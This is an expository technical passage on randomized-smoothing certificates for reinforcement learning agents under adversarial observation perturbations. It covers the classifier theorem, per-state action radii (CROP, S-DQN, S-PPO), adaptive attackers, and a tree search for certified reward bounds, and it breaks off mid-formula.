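# Randomized smoothing for reinforcement learning agents: certified bounds on actions and rewards, and how tight they are

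## Agents, attacks on their observations, and randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a small change to a neural network's input cannot change the resulting decision. The network runs on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and the spread of its answers gives a proven limit, called a certificate, on what any attacker can achieve with a change up to a given size. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and from 2021 on several groups applied it to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by collecting rewards. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations it meets later, so a proof about a single decision does not show how much damage an attacker can do over a whole run.

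### Agents, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. At time step t, the environment is in state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t of that state, picks an action a_t and collects a reward. The environment then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s_t and a_t. An episode is one run from start to finish, lasting H steps, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Some papers give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 gives the plain sum.

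A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which maps an observation to one action or to probabilities over the actions. Many agents base this rule on a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect to collect from now on if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates these values, and the greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

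CartPole is one of two simulated tasks that recur in this literature. The agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard version, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1, so the return equals the number of steps in the episode. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians), when the cart leaves the track, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version).

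Pong, an Atari video game, has a far larger input. The agent sees the screen, 210 by 160 pixels in three colour channels, and chooses among six actions. It gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own (Farama Foundation, *Pong*). In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) shrink the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stop the game at the first point. In their version, an episode lasts around 100 steps and has a return of 1 or 0.

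### Attacks on observations

The attacks considered here change what the agent observes but not the environment itself. At each step t, the attacker adds a perturbation δ_t to the observation o_t, the agent acts on o_t + δ_t, and the reward and next state depend on the true state and the action. The attack can therefore do harm only by changing the agent's actions. For example, a perturbation of 0.2 on the angle reading makes an upright pole look as if it is about to fall, and the agent may push the cart the wrong way. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) still use this threat model in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. It also covers unintentional sensor error, as Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Another line of work, also called robust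 reinforcement learning, assumes worst-case transition probabilities for the environment, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two.

Very small perturbations of this kind can greatly reduce an agent's return. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked trained agents on four Atari games. Their method computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input and changes every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more in many cases. Converting the image back to ordinary 8-bit values erases a change that small. The agent's input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation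 was at most 0.001 × √28,224 ≈ 0.17. Another version of the attack made large changes to a few pixels, and its best perturbation in Pong drew a fake ball below the real one.

An attacker also does not need to act at every step. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) reports that perturbing 1% of the frames in the game Breakout was enough to defeat a DQN agent completely.

Training an agent on attacked observations helps against the attacks used in training, but stronger attacks have repeatedly broken such defences. A certificate holds against every attack within its stated size, including attacks not yet devised. Some earlier certificates, such as CARRL and those built on the SA-MDP model of Zhang and colleagues, use no noise. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that methods that trace bounds through the layers of a network restrict its architecture and need more computation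 as it grows. Randomized smoothing works with any architecture and only requires running the network many times.

### Randomized smoothing of a classifier

The theorem behind most of the agent certificates comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier f that assigns an input x, a list of d numbers, to one of several classes. Its smoothed version g adds Gaussian noise z to x, with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

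g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + z) = c).

The parameter σ is the noise scale. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class A, and p_B that of the runner-up. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 0.9. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ whose Euclidean norm is smaller than

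R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about f, but the guarantee applies only to g, and the original network f may remain as fragile as before.

The proof constructs the worst classifier consistent with what we know about f. Without an attack, f receives X = x + z. Under the attack, it receives Y = x + δ + z, which has the same bell-shaped distribution with its centre shifted by δ. We know only that f returns A with probability p_A on X, so the worst classifier is the one that meets this condition and returns A as rarely as possible on Y. To construct it, we label points A in increasing order of the ratio of Y's density to X's density, until the labelled points have total probability p_A under X. This order keeps their total probability under Y as low as possible.

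This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests. Let S be the set of points v where μ_Y(v)/μ_X(v) ≤ t, with μ_X and μ_Y the two densities and t a positive threshold. If f gives A on X with probability at least P(X ∈ S), then it gives A on Y with probability at least P(Y ∈ S). This is because f can differ from the classifier that answers A exactly on S in only two ways. It may answer A at points outside S, where μ_Y is more than t times μ_X, or fail to answer A at points inside S, where μ_Y is at most t times μ_X. So the difference P(f(Y) = A) − P(Y ∈ S) is at least t times the difference P(f(X) = A) − P(X ∈ S), which is not negative by assumption.

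For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ the ratio works out to

μ_Y(v)/μ_X(v) = exp((δ·(v − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

The ratio depends on v only through δ·(v − x), which measures how far v lies from x in the direction of the attack. All points with the same ratio therefore lie on a plane perpendicular to δ. S is everything on one side of such a plane, so the worst classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ.

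The rest is a calculation in one dimension. To give S probability p_A under X, the plane has to stand at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ towards the plane (or further beyond it, if p_A is below one half), so class A keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A symmetric argument shows that the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A remains the most likely class as long as its lower bound exceeds this upper bound, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. In the example, a perturbation of norm 0.5 can lower the probability of A from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − 1) ≈ 0.61 at worst. At a norm of 0.64, the worst-case probability is one half.

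A bound is sound if no allowed attack can break it, up to a stated error probability, and tight if some case reaches it. The radius R is tight because, for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer. Two earlier proofs had given smaller radii. Tightness concerns the worst classifier, and a particular classifier may withstand much larger perturbations than its certificate guarantees. Suppose f gives class B only on an interval centered on x and class A everywhere else on the line. Moving away from x only makes B rarer, so if A is ahead at x, the smoothed answer never changes, even though R can be arbitrarily close to zero.

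Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice it is estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, and set p_B to one minus that bound. The resulting radius is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the bound on p_A stays slightly below 1 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

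More noise raises the factor σ but usually lowers p_A, because the network has to recognise its input through the noise. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of the images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and both right and certified to a radius of 3 on 12%. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class. A wrong answer can also have a large radius, so a certificate alone does not show that the answer is right.

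### What the certificates for agents certify

Certificates for agents differ in what they guarantee, in how the agent uses the noise, and in how they measure the attacker's budget.

An action certificate proves that the action in a given state cannot change under perturbations up to a stated size, the certified radius. A reward certificate is a proven lower bound on the return, or on a statistic of it such as the mean, under every allowed attack. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines both. If the action is certified in every state the agent visits, the attack has no effect on the return. But Kumar and colleagues point out that this argument fails if a single step is uncertified, even one that hardly matters. In Pong, for example, the agent can still win the point after a wrong move made while the ball is flying away from its paddle. A reward certificate can allow for such moves because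 it bounds only the return.

Smoothed agents use either an averaged policy or a single-draw policy. An averaged policy adds many noise samples to the observation in each state and acts on the average or majority vote of the resulting outputs. In CROP the agent averages the Q-values, Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + z, a)], and takes the action with the highest average. This is the direct counterpart of the smoothed classifier, and it multiplies the computation at every step by the number of samples. A single-draw policy adds one noise sample to each observation and acts on the result, which requires almost no extra computation. Its action in a given state varies between draws even without an attack, so there is no fixed action to certify and the guarantee has to be about the return. Kumar and colleagues use a single-draw policy throughout, and Wu and colleagues use one for some of their reward bounds.

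As for the attacker, a per-step budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed at each time step, so ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε for all t. Wu and colleagues assume this. An episode budget B limits the norm of all perturbations in an episode taken together:

√(‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + … + ‖δ_H‖²) ≤ B.

Kumar and colleagues assume this setting. Their agents look at several recent frames at once, and the attacker perturbs each frame only once, when it first arrives. The agent keeps the altered frame in memory, but the perturbation counts toward the attacker's budget only once.

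To convert one budget into the other, let an attacker use the full ε at each of H steps. The sum under the root is then Hε², and so

B = ε√H.

In a 200-step CartPole episode, a per-step budget of ε = 0.05 corresponds to an episode budget of B = 0.05 × √200 ≈ 0.71. Every attack within the per-step budget also stays within this episode budget, so a reward certificate for B = ε√H is also sound for ε. The converse does not hold, because an attacker with an episode budget of 0.71 may use all of it in one step, for example when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle, and make a perturbation about fourteen times larger than ε. A per-step certificate covers that attacker only if it holds for ε = 0.71 at every step. Comparing the budgets of two certificates without this conversion can be badly misleading.

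### Why the classifier theorem does not carry over directly

If the attacker fixes all the perturbations before the episode begins, the argument above applies to the whole episode treated as one large input. The noise samples from all H steps form one long vector. The return depends on this vector and the environment's randomness, and an attack with episode budget B moves the centre of the noise by at most B. If the return reaches some threshold with probability p without an attack, it therefore reaches that threshold with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under attack.

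A real attacker can be adaptive, choosing each perturbation based on everything seen so far, including the effects of earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode in which the true observations are fixed. The agent adds noise to its first observation and acts, and the action reveals something about the noise. The attacker then uses that information to choose the second perturbation.

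An attacker who reacts to the agent's actions can make the total offset, noise plus attack, non-Gaussian. Suppose each observation is a single number, and the agent moves right if the first noise sample is positive and left if it is negative. The attacker does nothing at the first step. At the second step, it adds b to the observation if the agent went right and subtracts b if it went left. If we plot the total offset at step one against the total offset at step two over many episodes, the points form a round Gaussian cloud around the origin when there is no attack. With the attack, the right half of the cloud moves up by b and the left half moves down by b. The resulting distribution is not Gaussian, so no single shift δ turns the first cloud into the second.

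The Neyman–Pearson lemma still applies, because it holds for any two densities, but it no longer implies a flat boundary. In this example, the worst set consists of the points below some height c in the right half of the plane and above −c in the left half, so its edge jumps where the halves meet. With more steps, and an attacker who also varies the size of each perturbation, the set can become so complicated that its probability is hard to calculate directly. Kumar and colleagues avoided this calculation by proving an adaptive version of the lemma.

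## Certifying the action chosen in a single state

An agent that picks one of a few discrete actions is in effect a classifier of its observations, so a certificate for one state can follow the classifier theorem closely. The network's output differs from a classifier's because Q-values have no fixed scale. Wu and colleagues average the Q-values over the noise. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, count how often each action has the highest Q-value. Almost any perturbation slightly changes a continuous action, such as the torque on a robot's joint, so Sun and colleagues instead prove a limit on how much the action can change.

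### Averaging the Q-values

The action certificate in CROP is called CROP-LoAct. The agent computes the Q-values for m noisy copies of the observation s, clips each one to a fixed interval [V_min, V_max], and averages them for each action a to estimate the smoothed value Q̃(s, a).

Even if Q jumps, Q̃ changes slowly with s, because the noise clouds around two nearby observations largely overlap. Wu and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how steep a function can be. If all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, a perturbation δ changes Q̃(s, a) by at most L‖δ‖, where

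L = ((V_max − V_min)/σ) · √(2/π).

The proof differentiates the Gaussian density, not the network, so it uses only the network's range. The constant L is twice as large as necessary, because the smoothed function's slope never exceeds L/2. The slope reaches L/2 at s when the network jumps from V_min to V_max at a plane through s.

This lemma alone would give a radius. An attack has to close the gap between the two best actions, and each of their values moves by at most L‖δ‖, so the action is safe up to the gap divided by 2L. CROP uses a sharper argument. It first rescales the smoothed values to lie between 0 and 1:

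q(s, a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min)/(V_max − V_min).

Now imagine a network that answers "yes" to action a with a probability equal to its rescaled Q-value. Under noise, it answers "yes" with probability q(s, a), and the bounds from the classifier proof apply to this probability. If q₁ is the rescaled value of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up, the best action therefore stays ahead for every perturbation smaller than

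r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

This is the radius of Cohen and colleagues with rescaled values in place of class probabilities.

The agent only has estimates of the smoothed values, so CROP adds a correction based on Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality limits how far the mean of m independent samples from a bounded range is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − α, the measured average exceeds the true one by no more than

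Δ = (V_max − V_min) · √(ln(1/α)/(2m)),

and the same holds in the other direction. CROP subtracts Δ from the average of the best action and adds Δ to that of the runner-up before it computes r. If the two averages are less than 2Δ apart, the state gets no certificate. The classifier of Cohen and colleagues can abstain in such cases, but an agent has to do something, and CROP's agent takes the action with the highest average anyway.

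Two details weaken the guarantee slightly. The error probability α applies to each bound separately, and a radius depends on at least two bounds, so the radius can be wrong with probability greater than α. The radius also assumes that the agent uses the exact averages. An attack just inside the radius may leave the best action with only a tiny lead, and an agent that estimates the averages from a finite sample may then pick another action.

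### The value range

The radius depends heavily on V_min and V_max. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the two best actions have smoothed values of 3 and −3, the noise scale is σ = 0.1, and the agent draws 100 samples with α = 0.05. If the range is [−10, 10], then Δ = 20 × 0.122 ≈ 2.45, and the corrected values are 0.55 and −0.55. These rescale to 0.528 and 0.472, which gives a radius of 0.05 × (0.069 + 0.069) ≈ 0.007. If the range is [−3.5, 3.5], Δ is only 0.86, and the corrected values are 2.14 and −2.14. These rescale to 0.806 and 0.194, and the radius rises to 0.05 × (0.864 + 0.864) ≈ 0.086.

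A wide range reduces the radius by pushing the rescaled values closer together and increasing the sampling correction. The formula gives the following radii for the same two actions with different numbers of samples.

| Value range | Exact averages | 10,000 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−10, 10] | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| [−3.5, 3.5] | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.086 |

The true range of a trained Q-network is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it by running the agent and recording the lowest and highest Q-values. Sun and colleagues object that these runs cover only a fraction of possible inputs. If the true range is much wider than the estimate, the computed radius is too large.

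Estimating the range of the network's outputs from recorded runs can make a certificate unsound. Suppose the observation s is a single number and the noise has σ = 0.1. Action 1 always has the value 3. Action 2 has the value −3, except at observations more than 0.3 above s, where the network outputs 500. The recorded runs never reached those observations, so the estimated range is [−3.5, 3.5]. Noise moves s into that region with a probability of only 0.00135, so all 100 samples miss it 87% of the time, and the computed radius is then 0.086. But a perturbation of 0.08 toward the region raises the probability to 0.0139. The true average of action 2 becomes −3 + 503 × 0.0139 ≈ 4.0, which is more than 3, so the chosen action changes even though the perturbation is within the certified radius.

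Clipping prevents this. In the example, it reduces the output of 500 to 3.5, so the attacked average of action 2 is only about −2.9. Wu and colleagues point out that their certificate is sound for any choice of V_min and V_max, because a clipped network has the range that the theorem assumes. The formula that Sun and colleagues attribute to CROP averages the raw outputs, and their objection is correct for an agent that acts on raw averages. But CROP's published algorithm clips the values both when it computes the radius and when it chooses the action.

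The clipping range is a setting of the agent and has to be chosen well. If the range is too narrow, several actions may be clipped to V_max under most noise samples, and the agent can no longer distinguish the best one by value.

### Counting votes

S-DQN, the discrete-action agent of Sun and colleagues, avoids the value range altogether. For every noisy copy of the observation, the agent records only which action has the highest Q-value. That action scores 1 and all others score 0. Sun and colleagues call this "hard" randomized smoothing. The average score of an action is the share of noisy copies in which it wins, and the agent takes the action with the largest share. (S-DQN also passes each noisy copy through a trained denoising network first, which does not affect the proof.)

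Vote shares are probabilities, so the shares of the best action and the runner-up can be used as p_A and p_B in the classifier radius without rescaling. The sampling correction is CROP's Δ with a value range of 1, which gives 0.122 for 100 samples and α = 0.05.

Voting and averaging can give very different radii, because voting ignores how large the differences between Q-values are. Suppose one action has the value 3.1 and another 3.0 in every noisy copy, with Q-values in the range [−3.5, 3.5]. At σ = 0.1, the averaging radius is 0.006 even if the averages are known exactly, and 10,000 samples don't estimate them precisely enough to certify any radius. The vote is unanimous, so voting certifies a radius of 0.116 with only 100 samples. In other states averaging does better. If the best action wins by a wide margin in 55% of the copies and loses narrowly in the rest, the voting radius is small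 because its vote share is barely above one half, but the averages are far apart. The two rules can also choose different actions, since an action that wins narrowly in most copies gets the most votes, but another that wins by a lot in the remaining copies may have the higher average.

The limit of 0.116 comes from the sampling correction. Even when the vote is unanimous, the corrected shares are 0.878 and 0.122, so the radius cannot exceed 1.16σ. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative for votes. Cohen and colleagues use an exact bound for counts of successes, which for 100 unanimous votes puts the best action's share at no less than 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970. The same samples would then give a radius of 1.89σ, over 60% larger.

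### Intervals for continuous actions

A policy for continuous actions outputs numbers, such as one torque per joint. Sun and colleagues smooth the policy by taking the median of each number over the noisy copies. Their agent, S-PPO, is named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training such policies. Its certificate is an interval for each number in the action.

Write h_p(s) for the p-th percentile of one coordinate when noise is added to observation s, so that h_0.5(s) is the median the agent uses. For every perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

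h_low(s) ≤ h_p(s + δ) ≤ h_high(s),

where low = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and high = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

To see why the lower limit holds, let c be h_low(s). Without an attack, the output is at most c with probability "low". An attack of size ε can raise this probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(low) + ε/σ), which equals p, so the p-th percentile under attack cannot fall below c. The upper limit follows in the same way.

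With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, for instance, the attacked median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the unattacked outputs. With only 100 samples, the correction for sampling error widens this interval to roughly the 21st and 79th percentiles. The method needs no value range, since both limits are percentiles of the network's own outputs. The interval's width depends on how much the outputs vary under noise, so if they hardly vary, it is narrow even for a large ε.

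Sun and colleagues summarise these intervals with a measure called Action Divergence. The limits on all coordinates form a box around the action, and Action Divergence is the length of the box's diagonal divided by 2ε, averaged over states and over budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For ordinary PPO agents smoothed only after training, it was 5.03 in Walker and 4.19 in Hopper, two simulated walking robots. Training with smoothing lowered it to 2.93 and 1.62, and combining this training with other robust training methods brought it as low as 1.13 and 0.66. Training with smoothing reduced the measure in eleven of twelve comparisons, all except one method in Walker.

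The largest value, 16.99, is for a Hopper agent trained against a learned attacker and smoothed afterwards. At ε = 0.1, its certified box of actions has a diagonal of about 3.4. Hopper has three joints with torques between −1 and 1, so the box of all permitted actions has a diagonal of 3.46, and the certificate rules out almost none of them. The best agent's diagonal at the same budget is about 0.13. Even a narrow interval does not show how a slightly wrong torque affects the robot's balance over the next hundred steps.

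### Measured radii

Wu and colleagues applied CROP-LoAct to agents trained with nine methods in four environments. The Atari tests, on Pong and Freeway, used 10,000 noise samples per state, α = 0.05, and ten episodes of 500 steps, with pixel values between 0 and 1. CARRL, which has to trace bounds through the network, ran only in CartPole and Highway, a driving simulation with a small input.

In Freeway, RadialRL, which trains the network on an upper bound of its worst-case loss, had the largest radii at every noise scale up to σ = 1.0, where its radius peaked at about 1.6. The radii for two versions of SA-MDP training, which penalises the network if a small perturbation can change its best action, kept growing up to σ = 4.0 and passed 2.0. Agents trained with the standard method, on noisy observations or on attacked observations had small radii at all noise scales because their performance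 collapsed as the noise grew.

In Pong, the version of SA-MDP that uses computed bounds on the network's output, rather than searching for attacks, was the most robust. Most Pong agents tolerated only noise scales σ between 0.01 and 0.03. With 10,000 samples, the formula gives a radius of at most about 2.25σ, so these agents' radii are below 0.07. For comparison, the attack by Huang and colleagues that halved the returns of many Atari agents had a norm of at most 0.17.

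The radii in Pong rise and fall during each point. The radius is small while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows after the opponent returns it, and is largest when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. It drops sharply once the ball leaves the screen. This happens because the Q-values of different actions are far apart only when the choice of action affects the outcome of the point. The states with the weakest certificates are therefore often those in which a wrong move does little harm, and the smallest radius in an episode can make the agent look more fragile than it is.

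Sun and colleagues compared voting with averaging in the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. They drew only 100 samples because they consider 10,000 impractical. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 runs of the network took 2 to 9 seconds per step. The last row of the table below gives the upper limit for 100 samples, 1.16σ.

| Agent | Pong (σ = 0.1) | Freeway (σ = 0.1) | RoadRunner (σ = 0.05) |
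|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN on a RadialRL network | 0.1044 | 0.1134 | 0.0576 |
| S-DQN with adversarial training | 0.0502 | 0.0766 | 0.0520 |
| S-DQN on a standard network | 0.0619 | 0.0774 | 0.0502 |
| Averaging, SA-MDP network | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0.0000 |
| Averaging, RadialRL network | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Averaging, standard network | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Upper limit for 100 samples | 0.1163 | 0.1163 | 0.0582 |

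S-DQN on a RadialRL network comes within about 10% of the limit in Pong and within 3% in the other two games, so more samples would probably increase its radii considerably. The zeros for averaging are also partly due to the small sample. With 100 samples, a state gets a certificate only if the averages of its two best actions differ by at least 24% of the value range, compared with 2.4% for 10,000 samples. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of voting, because S-DQN has a trained denoiser and the averaging agents do not.

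The radii also do not measure how well an agent plays, because a certificate proves only that a small attack will not change the agent's action, whether that action is good or bad. In Pong, the SA-MDP agent with averaging has almost the same radius as S-DQN on a standard network. But at this noise scale the SA-MDP agent loses every game 21 to 0, while S-DQN wins by about 20 points.

The certificate covers only the smoothed policy, not the same agent run without noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports a mean radius of 0.207 for policies smoothed after training. Smoothing any of the tested policies at σ = 0.1 reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65%, so the unsmoothed version is used instead. For that version, the radius is only a rough indicator of stability. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) increases the radii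 for single states during training to raise a bound on the return.

### Adaptive attackers and stacked frames

The certificate for an averaged policy that draws fresh noise in every state also holds against adaptive attackers, although Kumar and colleagues describe earlier single-step certificates as guarantees against non-adaptive ones. Its radius covers every perturbation up to a certain size, so it doesn't matter how the attacker chose one. The attacker may know the state and all past actions and noise, but has to fix δ_t before the agent draws the noise for step t. Given this history, δ_t is a fixed vector and the new noise is Gaussian and independent of it. The clean and attacked observations therefore follow Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means, as in the classifier proof. The problem in Kumar and colleagues' two-step example arises only when a proof has to treat the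 noise of several steps together. Wu and colleagues accordingly state that CROP-LoAct holds against adaptive attackers.

The noise has to be new in each state and unpredictable to the attacker. If the agent reuses one set of 100 noise samples in every state, an attacker who knows the set can search for a perturbation that works against those specific samples. An attacker who can predict the random number generator's output can do the same.

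An adaptive attacker can still benefit by waiting for a state whose radius is smaller than the per-step budget and attacking there. One changed action may lead the agent into states it would never have visited otherwise, and the radii computed along an undisturbed episode do not apply to those states.

Many agents act on a stack of recent frames, which affects both the budget and the noise. If a stack of four frames has a certified radius of 0.10 and the attacker can perturb each frame by up to ε, the perturbation of the whole stack can have a norm of √4 · ε = 2ε, so the certificate covers only ε ≤ 0.05 per frame. An altered frame also stays in the stack for four decisions, and the certified radius must be large enough at each one.

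The argument for adaptive attackers holds if the agent stores the frames as it received them and adds fresh noise to the entire stack at every step. It fails if the agent adds noise to each frame once, on arrival, and stores the noisy frame. Three of the four frames then carry old noise, whose effects the attacker may already have seen when choosing the next perturbation. Given that history, the old noise is fixed, so the noise on the whole stack is no longer the fresh Gaussian sample that the theorem requires. Kumar and colleagues store noisy frames in this way, but their proof remains valid because it certifies the return of the whole episode and counts the noise on each frame only once.

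## From certified actions to a reward bound by searching trajectories

A certified radius covers only one state, but damage from an attack builds up over an episode. Once an attacker can change an action, the agent may reach states outside the undisturbed episode, so the radii along that episode no longer bound the return. CROP-LoRE, Wu and colleagues' search algorithm, also computes the radii in those other states. It follows every sequence of actions that an attacker might be able to force and reports the lowest return among them, which is a certified lower bound on the averaged policy's return.

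### Which actions an attacker can force

The radius for a single state compares the best action with the runner-up. CROP-LoRE also needs to know when the attacker can force the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on. Rank the actions by their smoothed values, and let q_k be the rescaled value of the k-th best. The radius for the top k actions is

r^k = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1})).

If ε < r^k, the attacked agent still picks one of its k best actions. The proof is the same as for the single-state radius, with the action ranked k + 1 in place of the runner-up. For example, with σ = 0.5 and three actions with rescaled values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, r¹ ≈ 0.07 and r² ≈ 0.26. An attacker with ε = 0.1 may be able to force the second action but not the third, and at ε = 0.3 all three are possible.

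The correction for sampling error is the same as before. If two averages are too close to tell apart, the radius is zero, and the search treats the lower-ranked action as possible even without an attack. The bound at ε = 0 can therefore be lower than the return of the undisturbed episode, although Wu and colleagues describe the two as equal.

### Growing the tree

The search builds a tree whose root is the initial state. Each branch is an action that the attacker can force, and leads to the next state. The algorithm begins at ε = 0 and follows each branch until the episode ends or reaches H steps, adding up the rewards. When an action's radius is larger than the current ε, the algorithm puts the action in a priority queue, which returns the entry with the smallest radius first. Each entry records the state, the action, its radius and the reward collected so far.

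Once the search has followed every branch for the current budget, the lowest return at the ends of the branches is the bound. The algorithm then takes the entry with the smallest radius from the queue. This radius is the next budget at which the attacker gains an option, so the search can skip all budgets in between. The algorithm raises ε to this value, adds the new branch and everything that can follow it, and updates the bound. The output is a list of critical budgets with a bound for each, and the bound decreases in steps as the budget grows.

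The bound holds against adaptive attackers because each action certificate does. Whatever the attacker has seen, the agent's next action is one of those in the tree, so the whole episode follows some path through it. Treating the steps separately does not loosen the bound, because under a per-step budget an attack at one step leaves the budget for the next unchanged. If the radii gave exactly the actions the attacker can force, the lowest return in the tree would be the exact worst case. The bound is loose because the radii are computed for the worst network consistent with the measured averages, and because of the sampling correction. For agents that act on stacked frames, ε has to cover the perturbation of the whole stack.

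### A three-step example

Suppose an episode has three steps and the agent has two actions, A and B. It prefers A in every state. For each state, the table lists the radius within which the agent still chooses A, and the reward for each action. States are named by the actions taken so far.

| State | Radius | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
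| AA | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| BA | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

At ε = 0 the agent plays AAA and collects a reward of 3. The search queues action B once for each of the states Start, A and AA, with radii 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The bound is 3 for every budget below 0.10.

At ε = 0.10 the attacker can force B at the first step, which earns nothing. In state B the radius is 0.30, so the agent takes A and earns 1, and the alternative goes into the queue. In state BA the radius is only 0.05, so the attacker can choose the last action too. BAA returns 2 and BAB returns 1, so the bound falls to 1.

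The next critical budget is 0.15, which allows AAB. Its return is 2, so the bound does not change. At 0.20 the attacker can force B in state A. By then the agent has collected 2, which is more than the current bound, and later rewards cannot reduce that total, so the search drops the branch without running the network in state AB. At 0.30 the search reaches BB with no reward. The radius there is 0.25, so the attacker can also force BBB, which returns 0.

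| Per-step budget | Certified return |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.10 to below 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.30 and above | 0 |

The undisturbed episode alone would be misleading. Judging by its radii, an attacker with ε = 0.10 appears able to change only the first action, which by itself lowers the reward by one point. The second lost point comes from state BA, which the agent visits only under attack.

### Conditions and cost

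The search can drop a branch once its reward reaches the current bound (pruning), but only if no reward is negative. Pong normally scores a lost ball as −1, so Wu and colleagues score it as zero to allow pruning (they name Freeway at this point in their appendix, but Freeway has no ball). A certified return of zero is then trivial, because the return can't be negative. They also store the results for states already explored (memoization), so that the search doesn't repeat work when it reaches the same state by another route.

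The environment has to be deterministic, so that each action leads to one known state. Wu and colleagues meet this condition in Atari by fixing the random seed. In a random environment, every branch would split again for each possible outcome, and the lowest return would reflect the worst random outcomes as well as the attack. The bound applies to only one initial state, so an agent that can start in many states needs a separate search for each.

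The action set must be finite because each possible action gets its own branch. The search needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try another action, but it does not need a formula for how the environment works. For a robot, the certificate therefore depends on how closely the simulator matches the physical machine.

The probability that the reward bound is wrong grows with the size of the search tree. Each radius can be wrong with probability α, and a single wrong radius may cause the search to miss the worst branch. Wu and colleagues give the confidence in the whole bound as (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of explored states in which the attacker can act. They expect N to be small because real attackers usually perturb only a few steps. But their threat model lets the attacker perturb every step, and then N includes all explored states. With α = 0.05, as in their experiments,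 the confidence falls below one half when N reaches 14.

A smaller α solves this but makes the sampling correction moderately larger. To keep the total error probability at or below 5% over 1,000 states, α has to be 0.00005 in each state. With 10,000 samples, this increases the correction from 1.2% to 2.2% of the value range.

Computing time is a harder limit. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and with Freeway's three actions there are 3^200 of them in 200 steps, or about 10^95. Wu and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

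H·|S|·(log|S| + |A|·T),

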